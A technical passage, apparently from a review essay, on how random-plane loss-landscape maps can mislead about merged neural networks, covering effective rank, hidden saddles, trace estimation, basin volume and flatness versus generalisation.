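This limits what we can infer about two merged models from one pair of maps. If one model has an effective rank of 25, the other has 50, and their steep directions are unrelated, then by the same approximation the model with the lower effective rank has the rounder map about a third of the time. Using the same random directions for both models doesn't prevent this, because the same δ has unrelated components along the two sets of steep directions. It helps to the extent that the two Hessians share steep directions.

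Effective ranks in this range do occur. Fort and Scherlis used random low-dimensional slices to measure the ratio tr H/‖H‖_F in small image classifiers with freshly initialised weights. The square of this ratio is the effective rank. At the usual initialisation scale it was about 40, which corresponds to a typical curvature ratio of 1.5. Trained networks can have quite different values.

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer language model with 150 million weights and estimated its curvature spectrum over six orders of magnitude. They often found a group of large eigenvalues, whose number depends on the vocabulary size, followed by a tail in which the k-th eigenvalue falls off roughly as 1/k. A spectrum that followed 1/k exactly for 150 million eigenvalues would have an effective rank of about 230. In a random plane, the two curvatures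 would differ by roughly 15%, and the contours would be about 8% longer than wide, even though the largest eigenvalue would be 150 million times the smallest.

### What filter normalisation changes

Filter normalisation gives the random draw for each filter the same norm as the filter's weights. If filter j has mⱼ weights with norm ‖θⱼ‖, each entry of its part of δ has a mean square of ‖θⱼ‖²/mⱼ, and different entries are uncorrelated. The average curvature of the map then estimates a weighted trace:

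mean of A = Σⱼ (‖θⱼ‖²/mⱼ) · tr Hⱼ,

where Hⱼ is the block of the Hessian for the weights of filter j.

Suppose one filter of nine weights has norm 3 and a block with trace 1, and another of the same size has norm 0.3 and a block with trace 100. The second contributes 100 times as much as the first to the ordinary trace. In the weighted trace both contribute 1, since 9/9 × 1 = 1 and 0.09/9 × 100 = 1. The weighting is meant to cancel the effect of rescalings that leave the network's function unchanged. If such a rescaling multiplies a filter by 10, it divides the filter's curvatures by 100 and multiplies its squared norm by 100, so the product stays the same. Any biases or normalisation parameters that the procedure leaves out have weight zero and don't contribute to the curvature of the map.

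The normalisation also changes the effective rank, and with it the roundness. Suppose the curvature in each block is spread equally over its nine directions, with no interaction between the filters. The ordinary Hessian then has an effective rank of 9.2, because the small filter dominates. After normalisation all 18 directions contribute equally, so the effective rank rises to 18 and the map becomes rounder, although the model is the same.

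Normalised directions also have a fixed length, which slightly reduces the scatter between draws. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) gives the variance of A for a random direction of fixed length √N as

2·N/(N + 2)·(‖H‖²_F − (tr H)²/N).

This is zero for a perfectly isotropic surface, because every direction has the same curvature. For the Hessian with 1,000 steep directions, it is only 0.4% below the Gaussian value. Fixing the direction's length separately in each filter removes a little more of the scatter, but it barely changes the relation between elongation and effective rank as long as the curvature is spread over many filters.

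### Symmetry is not roundness

A map is centrally symmetric if the loss at (α, β) equals the loss at (−α, −β). Changing the sign of both coordinates leaves α², αβ and β² unchanged, so the quadratic part of the loss always has this symmetry. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so the loss has no linear part. Any map centred on a smooth stationary point is therefore symmetric to second order near its centre, whether the point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle.

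Symmetry does not imply isotropy. The two-weight bowl, for example, is exactly symmetric about its minimum but far from round. Zhang and colleagues' explanation relies on both properties, so each needs separate evidence.

A random direction δ is as likely as −δ, so the difference f(α, β) − f(−α, −β) averages to zero over draws for every model, at any distance from the centre. A single map can still be lopsided, but either side is equally likely to be the higher one.

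A merged model need not be a stationary point. Training pushes each parent's gradient towards zero on that parent's own loss, but averaging the parents' weights does not necessarily do the same for the merged model. If the merged model's gradient is g, the map has slope δᵀg along δ and ηᵀg along η at that point. For standard Gaussian directions, each slope has mean 0 and variance ‖g‖².

This tilt moves the lowest point of the map away from the centre. Along δ, the lowest point is at α = −δᵀg/A, which is typically a distance of about ‖g‖/tr H from the centre. The contour where the loss has risen by h has a radius of √(2h/tr H). The shift as a share of that radius is therefore about

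‖g‖ / √(2h·tr H).

Suppose the merged model's loss is e above the nearest minimum because the model is displaced from it in a direction with curvature λ. Its gradient then has norm √(2eλ), and the shift is √(eλ/(h·tr H)) times the radius.

If the merged model's loss in the million-weight example is 0.5 above the minimum and λ = 100, the contour for a rise of h = 1 is shifted by √(50/199,900) ≈ 1.6% of its radius. On a grid with 51 points per axis that extends to twice this radius in each direction, neighbouring points are 8% of the radius apart, so the shift is about a fifth of a grid step.

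The map shows a symmetric bowl, and the merged model appears to be at the bottom. The contour where the loss has risen by 1 is about 3.2 from the centre, and the lowest loss in the plane is about 0.0005 below the loss at the centre. However, a minimum with a loss 0.5 below the centre's is only 0.1 away in parameter space. The map doesn't show it because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the direction of that minimum. A bowl centred on a merged model is therefore not evidence that merging has found a minimum.

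The tilt is easier to see when a few directions account for most of the curvature. With 25 equal eigenvalues, λ is 1/25 of the trace, and the same excess loss shifts the contour by 14% of its radius.

Anyone with the grid values can check for a tilt directly by computing

½[f(α, β) − f(−α, −β)].

With the quadratic part removed, the remainder near the centre grows in proportion to distance if it comes from a gradient, and with the cube of distance if it comes from third-order terms. Computing δᵀg from the model's gradient g is more precise and takes one backward pass through the data. A visibly lopsided map at long range usually reflects the higher-order terms, which describe the surface far from the model.

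### Saddles that look like bowls

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, studied how often random planes reveal a saddle. They constructed loss functions with known curvatures, all 1 or −1 except for one zero, and drew 10,000 random planes through each saddle point.

Their results follow closely from the trace and effective rank. A plane shows a saddle when half the difference between its two curvatures exceeds the size of their average. Under the normal approximation, the probability of this is

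e^(−r/4) / √2.

For a balanced saddle with 500 positive and 500 negative curvatures, the trace and the effective rank are both zero, and the formula gives a 71% probability that a random plane shows the saddle. This agrees with Böttcher and Wheeler, who found that about 30% of planes failed to show it. With 800 positive and 200 negative curvatures, the effective rank is 360 and the probability is practically zero. Böttcher and Wheeler also saw no realistic chance of finding this saddle in a random plane, although a fifth of its principal directions lead downhill.

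In Böttcher and Wheeler's best-known example, only about 0.5% of planes showed the saddle. The loss function they give for it has 1,000 positive and 800 negative curvatures, but the paper is inconsistent about the count. The first version gave a general Hessian that would have 900 negative entries here. The revised version corrects this, but its figure caption still gives an excess of 100 positive eigenvalues, where the loss function has 200. The formula predicts that 0.3% of planes show the saddle if there are 800 negative curvatures and 19% if there are 900, so the reported 0.5% is only compatible with 800.

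With 1,000 positive and 800 negative eigenvalues, almost no random plane would show the saddle, but with 1,000 and 900, about one in five would. Fort and Scherlis give the same explanation for their untrained networks, where only a slim majority of the eigenvalues were positive but the curvature was positive along the vast majority of random directions. At their effective rank of 40, the formula predicts that roughly one plane in 30,000 would show a saddle.

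Böttcher and Wheeler then examined image classifiers that Li and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the most positive and most negative eigenvalues of the Hessian and plotted the loss along the corresponding eigenvectors and along filter-normalised random directions.

| Network | Weights | Most negative eigenvalue | Most positive eigenvalue | Size of the negative one relative to the positive |
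|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 855,770 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 | 0.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6,956,298 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 | 5.6% |

Both networks appeared to be at minima in the random planes and at saddles in the eigenvector planes. For ResNet-56, moving along the direction hidden in the random planes lowered the training loss only slightly. For DenseNet-121, it led to a point where the training loss was less than a tenth of its value at the trained solution, but the test loss was relatively large. There was little left to gain, because the trained solution already had a training loss of 0.0008 and classified every training image correctly.

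They also trained two small networks to approximate a function of one variable. The best point in the eigenvector plane had a training loss 9% below the best in the random plane for the 2-layer network and 26% below for the 10-layer one. Test loss was also lower, by 1% and 6%. Overlooking a downhill direction can therefore mean missing a slightly better model.

### Are plotted curvatures weighted averages?

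Li and colleagues had already warned that a plot that looks convex does not prove that the loss is convex. They argued that the principal curvatures of a random-plane plot are weighted averages of the full surface's principal curvatures, with chi-square random variables (squares of normal ones) as the weights. Böttcher and Wheeler reject this weighted-average claim, arguing that the plotted curvatures come from weighted averages of the Hessian's entries, not its eigenvalues. They repeat the objection in *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

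A small example is enough to test it. Let H have eigenvalues 2, 1 and −2 along the three coordinate axes, and take δ = (1, 1, 0) and η = (1, 0, 1). Then A = 3, B = 2 and C = 0, and the plotted curvatures are 4 and −1. Both are weighted sums of the eigenvalues:

4 = 1.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2)

−1 = 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2)

The weights are the squared components of the directions in which the map is most and least curved, which here are (2δ + η)/√5 and (δ − 2η)/√5. The same construction works for any Hessian and any plane, because each plotted curvature is the second derivative along some combination u of δ and η. That derivative equals Σ λᵢuᵢ², where λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues and uᵢ are the components of u along its principal axes, so the weights uᵢ² are never negative.

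Li and colleagues are therefore right that the plotted curvatures are weighted combinations of the eigenvalues, but their description of the weights needs two corrections. First, the weights add up to about N for Gaussian directions, so the combination is a weighted sum, not an average, unless one divides by N. Second, the weights are exactly chi-square only along a direction fixed in advance, such as δ. The most curved direction in the plane depends on the Hessian, so its weights are skewed towards the large eigenvalues. Böttcher and Wheeler's description in terms of the Hessian's entries is also correct, but it expresses the same curvatures in different coordinates and does not rule out Li and colleagues' account.

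The two papers mostly agree on the practical question. Both groups take a bowl-shaped random plane to indicate that positive curvature predominates overall, and both computed extreme eigenvalues to look for hidden negative curvature. Li and colleagues mapped the ratio of the most negative to the most positive eigenvalue and reported that it stayed below 1% over a large region for convex-looking surfaces such as DenseNet's. Böttcher and Wheeler found a higher ratio, 5.6%, at the trained DenseNet-121, so a ratio below 1% can't be assumed at every point. The ratio also doesn't show how many eigenvalues are negative.

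Because the weights are non-negative, a weighted sum of the eigenvalues of H can be negative only if at least one eigenvalue is negative. Negative curvature anywhere in the slice therefore proves that the full surface has negative curvature at that point. The converse is false, since the constructed saddles have negative curvature that does not appear in the slice.

A bowl is still some evidence that the trace is positive. In the balanced saddle, where the trace is zero, about 15% of planes show a bowl and another 15% a dome, so three independent planes would all show bowls only about 0.3% of the time.

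### Estimating the trace from a map

The curvature along a random direction has mean tr H, so averaging it over several directions estimates the trace. Numerical analysts usually compute this average from products of the Hessian with random vectors, which is called the Girard–Hutchinson method, or simply Hutchinson's method. Böttcher and Wheeler compute it from loss values alone, by fitting a parabola along each random line to 50 evenly spaced points with α between −0.05 and 0.05. On the saddles they constructed, their estimates converged about as fast as Hutchinson's method did with the same random vectors.

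The simplest version needs three loss values per line:

A ≈ [f(α) − 2f(0) + f(−α)] / α².

The slope cancels, so this also works for a merged model with a nonzero gradient. Estimating the ordinary trace requires unnormalised directions, because filter-normalised directions give the weighted trace.

*Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) shows that the variance of the average over k Gaussian directions is 2‖H‖²_F/k. The relative error is therefore √(2/(kr)), where r is the effective rank. Reducing the error to 5% takes 32 lines when the effective rank is 25, while a single line is accurate to about 2% when it is 4,000.

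Böttcher and Wheeler needed 1,000 to 10,000 planes to bring the averages of A, B and C within about 2 to 4 of their expected values. In the example with 800 positive and 200 negative curvatures, the trace is 600, so an error of 4 is less than 1%. One plane already gives that trace to within about 5%. The large number of planes matters when the trace is close to zero. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) notes that no bound on the relative error is realistic when positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. In this case, a map may look flat even though the loss has large curvatures of opposite sign.

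*Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) recommends against Gaussian directions when only the trace is being estimated, because directions of fixed length, or with every entry randomly set to 1 or −1, give estimates with lower variance. The difference is large when the eigenvalues cluster around a value far from zero or when the Hessian has a heavy diagonal.

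The step is harder to choose. A parabola describes the loss only near the model, so a second difference over a longer step no longer measures the curvature at the model. Granziol and Juarev (2026) prove in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* that the three-point second difference with step ε exactly equals a weighted average of the curvature along the line from −ε to ε. The weight is highest at the centre and falls linearly to zero at the ends.

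The one-dimensional loss ½x² − 0.001·cos(100x) is a parabola with tiny ripples. Its curvature at x = 0 is 11, of which the ripples contribute 10. With a step of 0.5, the three-point formula gives 1.00. Both values are correct, but the first is the local curvature and the second is an average over the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. The width of a visible contour corresponds to the averaged curvature, while an optimiser taking very small steps would encounter the local one. Averaging weakens the one-way rule: a negative second difference proves that the curvature is negative somewhere between −ε and ε, but not necessarily at the model itself.

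Some evidence suggests that the quadratic description holds for a useful distance around trained language models. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss of their 150-million-weight model with a quadratic approximation and continued training on it. When they started 90% of the way through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for another 8 to 10% of the training budget. From the earliest checkpoints, it failed almost at once. They used a version of the curvature matrix without negative eigenvalues and followed an optimiser's steps rather than random directions. A map that extends from the model by a distance equal to the norm of its weights covers distances that this experiment didn't test.

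When steps are very short, rounding errors become larger than the change in loss. Granziol and Juarev analyse this for differences of gradients. With 32-bit numbers, the best step is about 0.001 to 0.01 and errors are of order 0.00001. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, the best step is about 0.1 and the error about 0.01. A second difference of loss values is even more sensitive to rounding, because it divides the error by the square of the step. A simple check is to repeat the estimate with half the step. If the two results differ by more than errors in the loss values can explain, the loss is approximately quadratic only over a range shorter than the original step.

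If gradients are available, Hessian–vector products are usually the better method. In Granziol and Juarev's implementation, each product takes two ordinary gradient passes, or about 22 seconds for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on eight graphics cards. They ran it on models with up to 100 billion weights.

Finished maps can also provide a rough estimate of the effective rank. For Gaussian directions, the squared difference between the plotted curvatures has a mean of exactly 8‖H‖²_F. With T for the average of (A + C)/2 over several draws and Q for the average of (κ₊ − κ₋)²,

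r ≈ 8T²/Q.

One draw is nearly useless for estimating Q, because the standard deviation of the squared difference is about as large as its mean. Ten independent draws reduce the error in Q to about 30%, which would be enough to distinguish an effective rank of 25 from one of 400, but not reliably from one of 35.

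## What a random plane leaves out

A few dozen random directions can show with high confidence what holds for most directions. Suppose 44 directions are drawn at random through a model, and the loss rises on both sides along every one. If fewer than 90% of all directions had this property, the chance of seeing it in all 44 would be below 0.9⁴⁴, or 0.97%. So we can say with 99% confidence that at least 90% of directions have the property.

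The calculation works for any number of weights, provided that the draws are independent and nobody chose the property after seeing the results. If all n draws succeed, the guaranteed share is 0.01^(1/n).

| Independent draws, all successful | Minimum share of directions, with 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 44 | 90% |
| 459 | 99% |

Each random draw gives one pair of directions, and so one plane. A paper that prints a single map per model therefore shows very little about other planes, unless there is a separate reason to expect them to look alike, such as a high effective rank.

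### A test on a language model

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B with a sample of 100,000 directions, using AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. A direction counted as a success if the perturbed model lost no performance on the benchmark. Some directions failed, so they used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the calculation above to samples with failures. Their two-sided version is slightly stricter and would require 51 straight successes, rather than 44, to establish a 90% success rate.

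They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions preserve the score when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, and more than 65% do at 0.02. With 100,000 samples, these lower bounds are less than half a percentage point below the observed shares. So if the first bound is close to 90%, nearly a tenth of the sampled directions lowered the score, and a larger sample would not change that.

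The noise scale is less certain, because the paper gives inconsistent values. It describes the test as covering noise up to 0.003, but reports results for 0.01 and 0.02. For a related test of the average score, it gives 0.003 in one place, 0.01 in another and 0.03 in a third. The raw scores best fit the smallest value, since safety stays perfect only up to 0.001. The evidence that the basin exists is good, but the estimate of its width could be wrong by a factor of ten.

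Chen and colleagues also plotted six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, had no flat-bottomed basin. The 7-billion model had a clear one, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide. They didn't normalise the directions, so this comparison also depends on how large each model's weights are.

### Where the flat floor comes from

The flat floor comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, and it disappeared when Chen and colleagues plotted a likelihood-based score for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

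Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%, and it always outputs the likelier one. If noise lowers the first probability to 55%, the output is still right, so the score doesn't change, but the log loss rises from 0.36 to 0.60. The score on that question drops only when the probability falls below 50%, and it then goes from 1 to 0.

Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold effect is not the whole explanation. They added noise to the 7-billion-parameter model and asked it for help with hacking, always taking the most probable token. The noise was large enough to change the wording of the answers, but all of the perturbed models still refused. This is suggestive at best, because they tested one prompt on a handful of perturbed models. Chen and colleagues also found narrower basins on harder benchmarks, but the threshold effect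 alone would produce this too if models answer hard questions by smaller margins.

A flat floor in a map of benchmark scores doesn't mean that the loss is flat there. A map of the log loss on the same data would show whether two merged models differ inside the floor.

### Why random directions miss particular ones

A statement can be true of 99.9999% of directions and still not cover any that matter for training or merging.

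In a large model, a random Gaussian direction is almost perpendicular to any direction u fixed in advance, such as the gradient or the line from one parent model to another. A Gaussian vector with N entries has length about √N, but its component along u is a single standard normal number z, however large N is. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore about z/√N. For 3 billion weights, the cosine is typically about 0.000015 in size, the same as for two random directions, so the angle is within about a thousandth of a degree of 90°.

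Drawing more random directions barely helps, since the best of a million would typically have a cosine of about 0.00009 with u. The chance that a single draw reaches 0.01 is roughly 1 in 10^65,000. Using a plane instead of a line also adds little, because the direction in a random plane closest to u typically has a cosine of about 0.00002.

Random noise therefore moves a model a long way in total but almost nowhere along u. For example, a model with 3 billion weights might score perfectly everywhere except beyond a flat wall that is perpendicular to u and 0.01 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight moves the model a distance of about 164, but only 0.003z of that is along u, where z is a standard normal draw. The model crosses the wall when z exceeds 3.33, which happens about once in 2,300 draws, so 44 draws would all miss the wall 98% of the time. It would be correct to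 conclude that at least 90% of directions are safe, but a step of just over 0.01 along u would still ruin the model.

Random planes miss downhill directions for the same reason that they hide saddles. Chen and colleagues accept that their models are not at exact minima and that some directions must still lead downhill. They say their plots don't show these directions because a random direction rarely has any useful overlap with them.

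### Slices along chosen directions

Experiments on image classifiers had already shown how much the choice of direction matters. In 2024, Li, Li and Zhan sliced the loss landscapes of several networks along Gaussian directions and almost always got a simple valley with the model at the bottom. The exceptions were mostly poorly trained networks or chaotic stretches where the loss was higher than that of random guessing. In most of their plots, the five curves averaged just one stationary point each, at the model itself.

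They then drew 100 Gaussian directions and measured the angles to two known descent directions, the negative gradient and the line to a later checkpoint. The angles all lay between about 89.75 and 90.25 degrees. This matches the formula, which gives a standard deviation of 0.09 degrees for a network with 395,000 weights, the size of their smallest. When they followed the random direction that overlapped most with the negative gradient for ten times the distance, the loss hardly fell.

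Directions that they chose or searched for gave other shapes:

- Towards a later checkpoint, the loss fell on one side and rose on the other.
- Towards an independently trained network, it rose over a ridge and fell into a second valley.
- Along directions of negative curvature, it could fall on both sides. Two such directions together gave a surface like the bottom of a wine bottle, and one combined with a direction of positive curvature gave a saddle.

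They also found downhill directions without computing the Hessian. Their algorithm starts with a direction of zero length, repeatedly picks a point on the line through the model, and adjusts the direction to lower the loss there. This produced clear peaks at the centre for networks early in training. For networks at the end of training, the loss was already so low that it was hard to find any direction along which it fell on both sides. So the bowl in a random slice of a fully trained classifier leaves out the ridges and second valleys, but no large improvement of this kind that their search could find.

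Chen and colleagues did a similar comparison for language models, but looked for damage instead of improvement. They used gradient steps to search for the direction that hurts a model most, and scaled it to the same length as random noise. In all three models, every capability they measured collapsed at the smallest step plotted. The basin that looks wide in a random slice is extremely narrow along this direction.

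Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took the displacement from Qwen2.5-7B to each of three fine-tuned versions and scaled it to the length of random noise. The slice towards another official release of the model looked much like a random one. The basin was narrower towards a version tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Safety collapsed quickly towards a version tuned on harmful examples, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. A displacement can therefore be harmless for one capability and close to the worst case for another. Task arithmetic adds fine-tuning displacements together, so they matter more to merging than random directions do.

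Chen and colleagues nevertheless treat damage from random noise as an upper bound on damage from benign fine-tuning, reasoning that training meant to improve a model should harm it less than random noise does. Their own results don't support this at equal distances. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights and measured its loss on text like its training data. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, which moves the weights a distance of about 56, raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, moved the weights only 0.56 but raised the loss to 3.51.

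Resistance to noise partly carried over to fine-tuning. Of the six training methods compared, adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training produced the model that degraded least under the largest noise and forgot least at the largest fine-tuning distance. Among the other methods, resistance to noise predicted forgetting less reliably. One model trained with a mild form of dropout tolerated the largest noise better than the ordinary model (a loss of 4.97 against 7.41) but did worse when fine-tuned on C4 (10.42 against 8.53).

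### A guarantee for every direction

There is a way to get from random noise to a statement about every direction, but the price is high. Chen and colleagues use randomised smoothing, a method from research on adversarial inputs. Let s̄(θ) be the average score of the model when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For any benchmark scored between 0 and 1 and any displacement Δ,

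s̄(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̄(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

In Chen and colleagues' example, σ is 0.003 and the smoothed score is 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guarantee falls to 0.5 when the displacement ‖Δ‖ reaches 1.28σ, or about 0.0038. The noise used to establish the guarantee has a length of about 260 for the model's 7.6 billion weights (they round to 7 billion and get 251). This is almost 70,000 times the displacement at which the guarantee falls to 0.5.

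Better algebra would not give a stronger guarantee. If the wall from the earlier example is 0.0038 away from the model, noise pushes the model over it one time in ten, so the smoothed score is 0.9. Moving the model 0.0038 towards the wall puts it at the edge, where the smoothed score is 0.5, exactly the bound. The smoothed score alone can't rule out a wall like this, so a stronger guarantee would require more information about the model.

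Even light fine-tuning moves the model much further. Chen and colleagues list displacements of 0.25 and 3.14 for two runs on Alpaca with different learning rates, and at either distance the formula guarantees essentially nothing. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the guaranteed region, but say that it stays inside the basin because the displacements are shorter than 251. One pair in their table, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek and the model it started from, is 359 apart, which exceeds that limit. Even a displacement below 251 is weak evidence that the model stayed in the basin, because 251 is how far it can move along random directions, and a much shorter step in a worse direction can leave the basin.

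The theorem also concerns the noise-averaged score s̄, not the fine-tuned model's own score. If the score were 1 everywhere except in a tiny region around the fine-tuned model, s̄ would stay near 1 even though the model scored 0. To benefit from the guarantee, one would have to run the model with noise added to its weights.

### Width is not volume

A wide bowl on a map suggests that the basin has a large volume in parameter space, but estimating that volume is much harder than measuring the bowl's width.

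Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define the region around a model by what the networks in it do. It contains the points that one can reach from the model in a straight line without the outputs changing by more than a set amount. The natural estimator draws random directions u, finds the distance r(u) to the edge along each, and averages:

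volume ≈ V_N × average of r(u)^N,

where V_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. This estimator is unbiased, and yet it is almost always too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

A bowl with a million dimensions shows how both can be true. Half of its principal directions have curvature 1, half have curvature 0.01, and its edge is where the loss has risen by ½. The basin extends a distance of 1 along the first half and 10 along the second. A random direction mixes all of them, so its curvature is very close to the average, 0.505, and it reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.41. The volume depends instead on the geometric mean of the principal radii, which is √(1 × 10) = 3.16. A volume estimate from a typical random direction is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)^1,000,000, or about 10^352,000. The average over all directions is correct in theory only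 because extremely rare directions, which lie mostly along the long axes, contribute enormous values.

A bowl with curvature 0.505 in every direction has the same trace as the previous bowl, whose effective rank is about 510,000, so random maps of both would show equally wide circles. Their volumes differ by 352,000 orders of magnitude because volume depends on the product of the curvatures, while a random map reflects their sum.

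Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for this in the average. They identify likely flat directions from statistics that the Adam optimiser already keeps for each weight. The corrected estimator is still unbiased, and because the quantity it estimates is positive, the chance of overshooting by a factor of 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. They can therefore treat a larger estimate as more accurate. They put the chance of randomly initialising a network that behaves almost identically to Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

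Scherlis and Belrose also compared two image classifiers, one deliberately trained to do badly on held-out data. The badly performing one had the smaller estimated volume, with or without the correction. But the estimates depend heavily on rare samples. For the normal classifier, one outlier dominated the uncorrected estimate, and they say it is unclear how close even the corrected estimates are to the truth.

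### When random directions do find improvements

Work on large language models seems to contradict the evidence so far that random directions are bad at finding anything specific. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models and counted how often the perturbed model matched or beat the original. On GSM8K, the share rose from 0% for the 0.5-billion-weight model to 64% for the 32-billion-weight model. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, it rose from 8% to 60%.

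A random direction can improve the score even though it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the score changed linearly with the weights, half of all random directions would improve it, because a random direction is as likely to point up the slope as down. But the gain would typically be only about 1/√N of the gain from an equally long step along the gradient, where N is the number of weights.

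The 64% should also be compared with a baseline. If noise had no effect on a model and scores varied only through sampling error, at least half of the perturbed models should still match or beat the original. Some of the rise from 0% to 64% could therefore reflect large models tolerating noise, as in Chen and colleagues' wider basins, rather than having many better models nearby. Gan and Isola do have stronger evidence for better models nearby. The share of perturbations that improve the score by a clear margin, such as 5%, also grows with model size. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the single best perturbation, chosen on training examples, substantially beat the original on test data.

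They describe the improved models as specialists because perturbations that help most on one task tend to hurt on others. They also found that perturbation rankings were less correlated across tasks in larger models. The correlation would also be lower if larger models barely responded to the noise and sampling error determined the rankings, so this result is weaker evidence for specialisation than it looks.

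Averaging losses across tasks can hide steep slopes in the individual losses. Suppose that along some direction x, the loss is 1 + 5x on one task and 1 − 5x on another. The average is 1 everywhere, so a map of the average loss can be perfectly flat at a merged model that is far from the best available point for either task.

Gan and Isola draw up to 5,000 perturbations, keep the 50 that score best on 200 examples, and choose each answer by a vote among the resulting models. This reached 86.7% accuracy on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong.

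Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then looked for simpler ways to get them. Perturbing a single block of the network recovered much of the improvement, as did adding a fixed random bias to the model's score for each possible next token, without changing the weights. The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems.

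| Method | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Vote of the best models with perturbed weights, from 5,000 draws | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Vote of the best models with biased token scores, from 1,000 draws | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Vote over random samples from the original model | 92.1% | 77.7% |
| Weight average ("model soup"), from 1,000 draws | 68.4% | 62.0% |

For this model, voting accounted for most of the gain. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too unreliable to vote on. Dufour and colleagues claim only that these gains don't require useful structure in the region around the weights, not that the region has none. Their language experiments also used models with well under 32 billion weights, the size at which Gan and Isola found the most improvements.

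The last row is closest to model merging. Averaging weights gave almost none of the benefit of voting. This is expected geometrically, because the average of 50 independent noise vectors is about seven times shorter than each of them, so the merged model is much closer to the original than its parents are. Fine-tuned parents are different because their displacements are not random.

Random search also finds some kinds of improvement much more easily than others. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or format. For each behaviour, they trained a fixed vector per layer that produces it when added to the model's internal signals. They measured how wide the region for each behaviour is by rescaling and rotating these vectors until half of the effect was gone.

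They also tried 300 random weight perturbations for each model and behaviour, kept the best 20, and retested those on new data. For the three behaviours with the narrowest regions, the search found no improvement that held up in any of the 18 models. It succeeded for none of the model-behaviour pairs in the narrowest quarter and 17% of those in the widest quarter. On GSM8K it succeeded in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 selected perturbations still beat the original model on new data.

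Improvements may exist even if none of 300 random perturbations helps. If 1% of perturbations improved the model, 300 draws would miss all of them about 5% of the time. If an improvement required a cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with one particular direction in a model with billions of weights, no feasible number of random draws would find it.

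## Does a wider or rounder basin mean better generalisation?

When people apply the belief that flat minima generalise well to loss maps, they make two claims, that wider basins generalise better and that rounder basins do. A wide basin has low average curvature, so its Hessian has a small trace. A round basin has curvature spread evenly across many directions, so its Hessian has a high effective rank. A basin can have either property without the other. Most of the arguments and experiments concern width.

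### Arguments for width

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues begin *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* with the common intuition that the test loss looks like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. At the training minimum, the test loss would then be ½sᵀHs above its own minimum, where s is the shift and H is the Hessian. This gap is small if the basin is wide.

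The shift between the training and test minima can depend on the curvature, which weakens the argument. Suppose a network with one weight w outputs cw, for a fixed number c, and the right output is 1.0 in the training data and 1.2 in the test data. The loss is half the squared error, so its curvature is c². With c = 1, the training minimum is at w = 1 and the test minimum is at w = 1.2. With c = 10, the curvature is 100 times as large, but the minima are at 0.1 and 0.12, so the shift is a tenth as large. The trained model's test loss is 0.02 in both cases.

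*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) connects flatness with a wide margin. If small changes to the weights leave a classifier's predictions on the training examples unchanged, its decision boundary is probably some distance from those examples, and similar new examples will fall on the right side. At a sharp minimum, the boundary passes close to the training data.

A more formal argument comes from PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern a model with random noise added to its weights. In a common version, for a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

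test loss under noise ≤ training loss under noise + √((K + log(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

K measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the training data. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every weight, one centred on the trained weights θ and the other on θ₀, then K = ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2σ²). Near a minimum, the noise raises the training loss by about ½σ² tr H. A wider basin allows a larger σ for the same rise in loss, and making σ ten times larger divides K by 100.

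This bound depends on the size of the weights as well as on sharpness. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points out that simple rescalings that reduce one often increase the other. If batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights and θ₀ is zero, enlarging the weights makes the basin look wider but doesn't change the best available bound.

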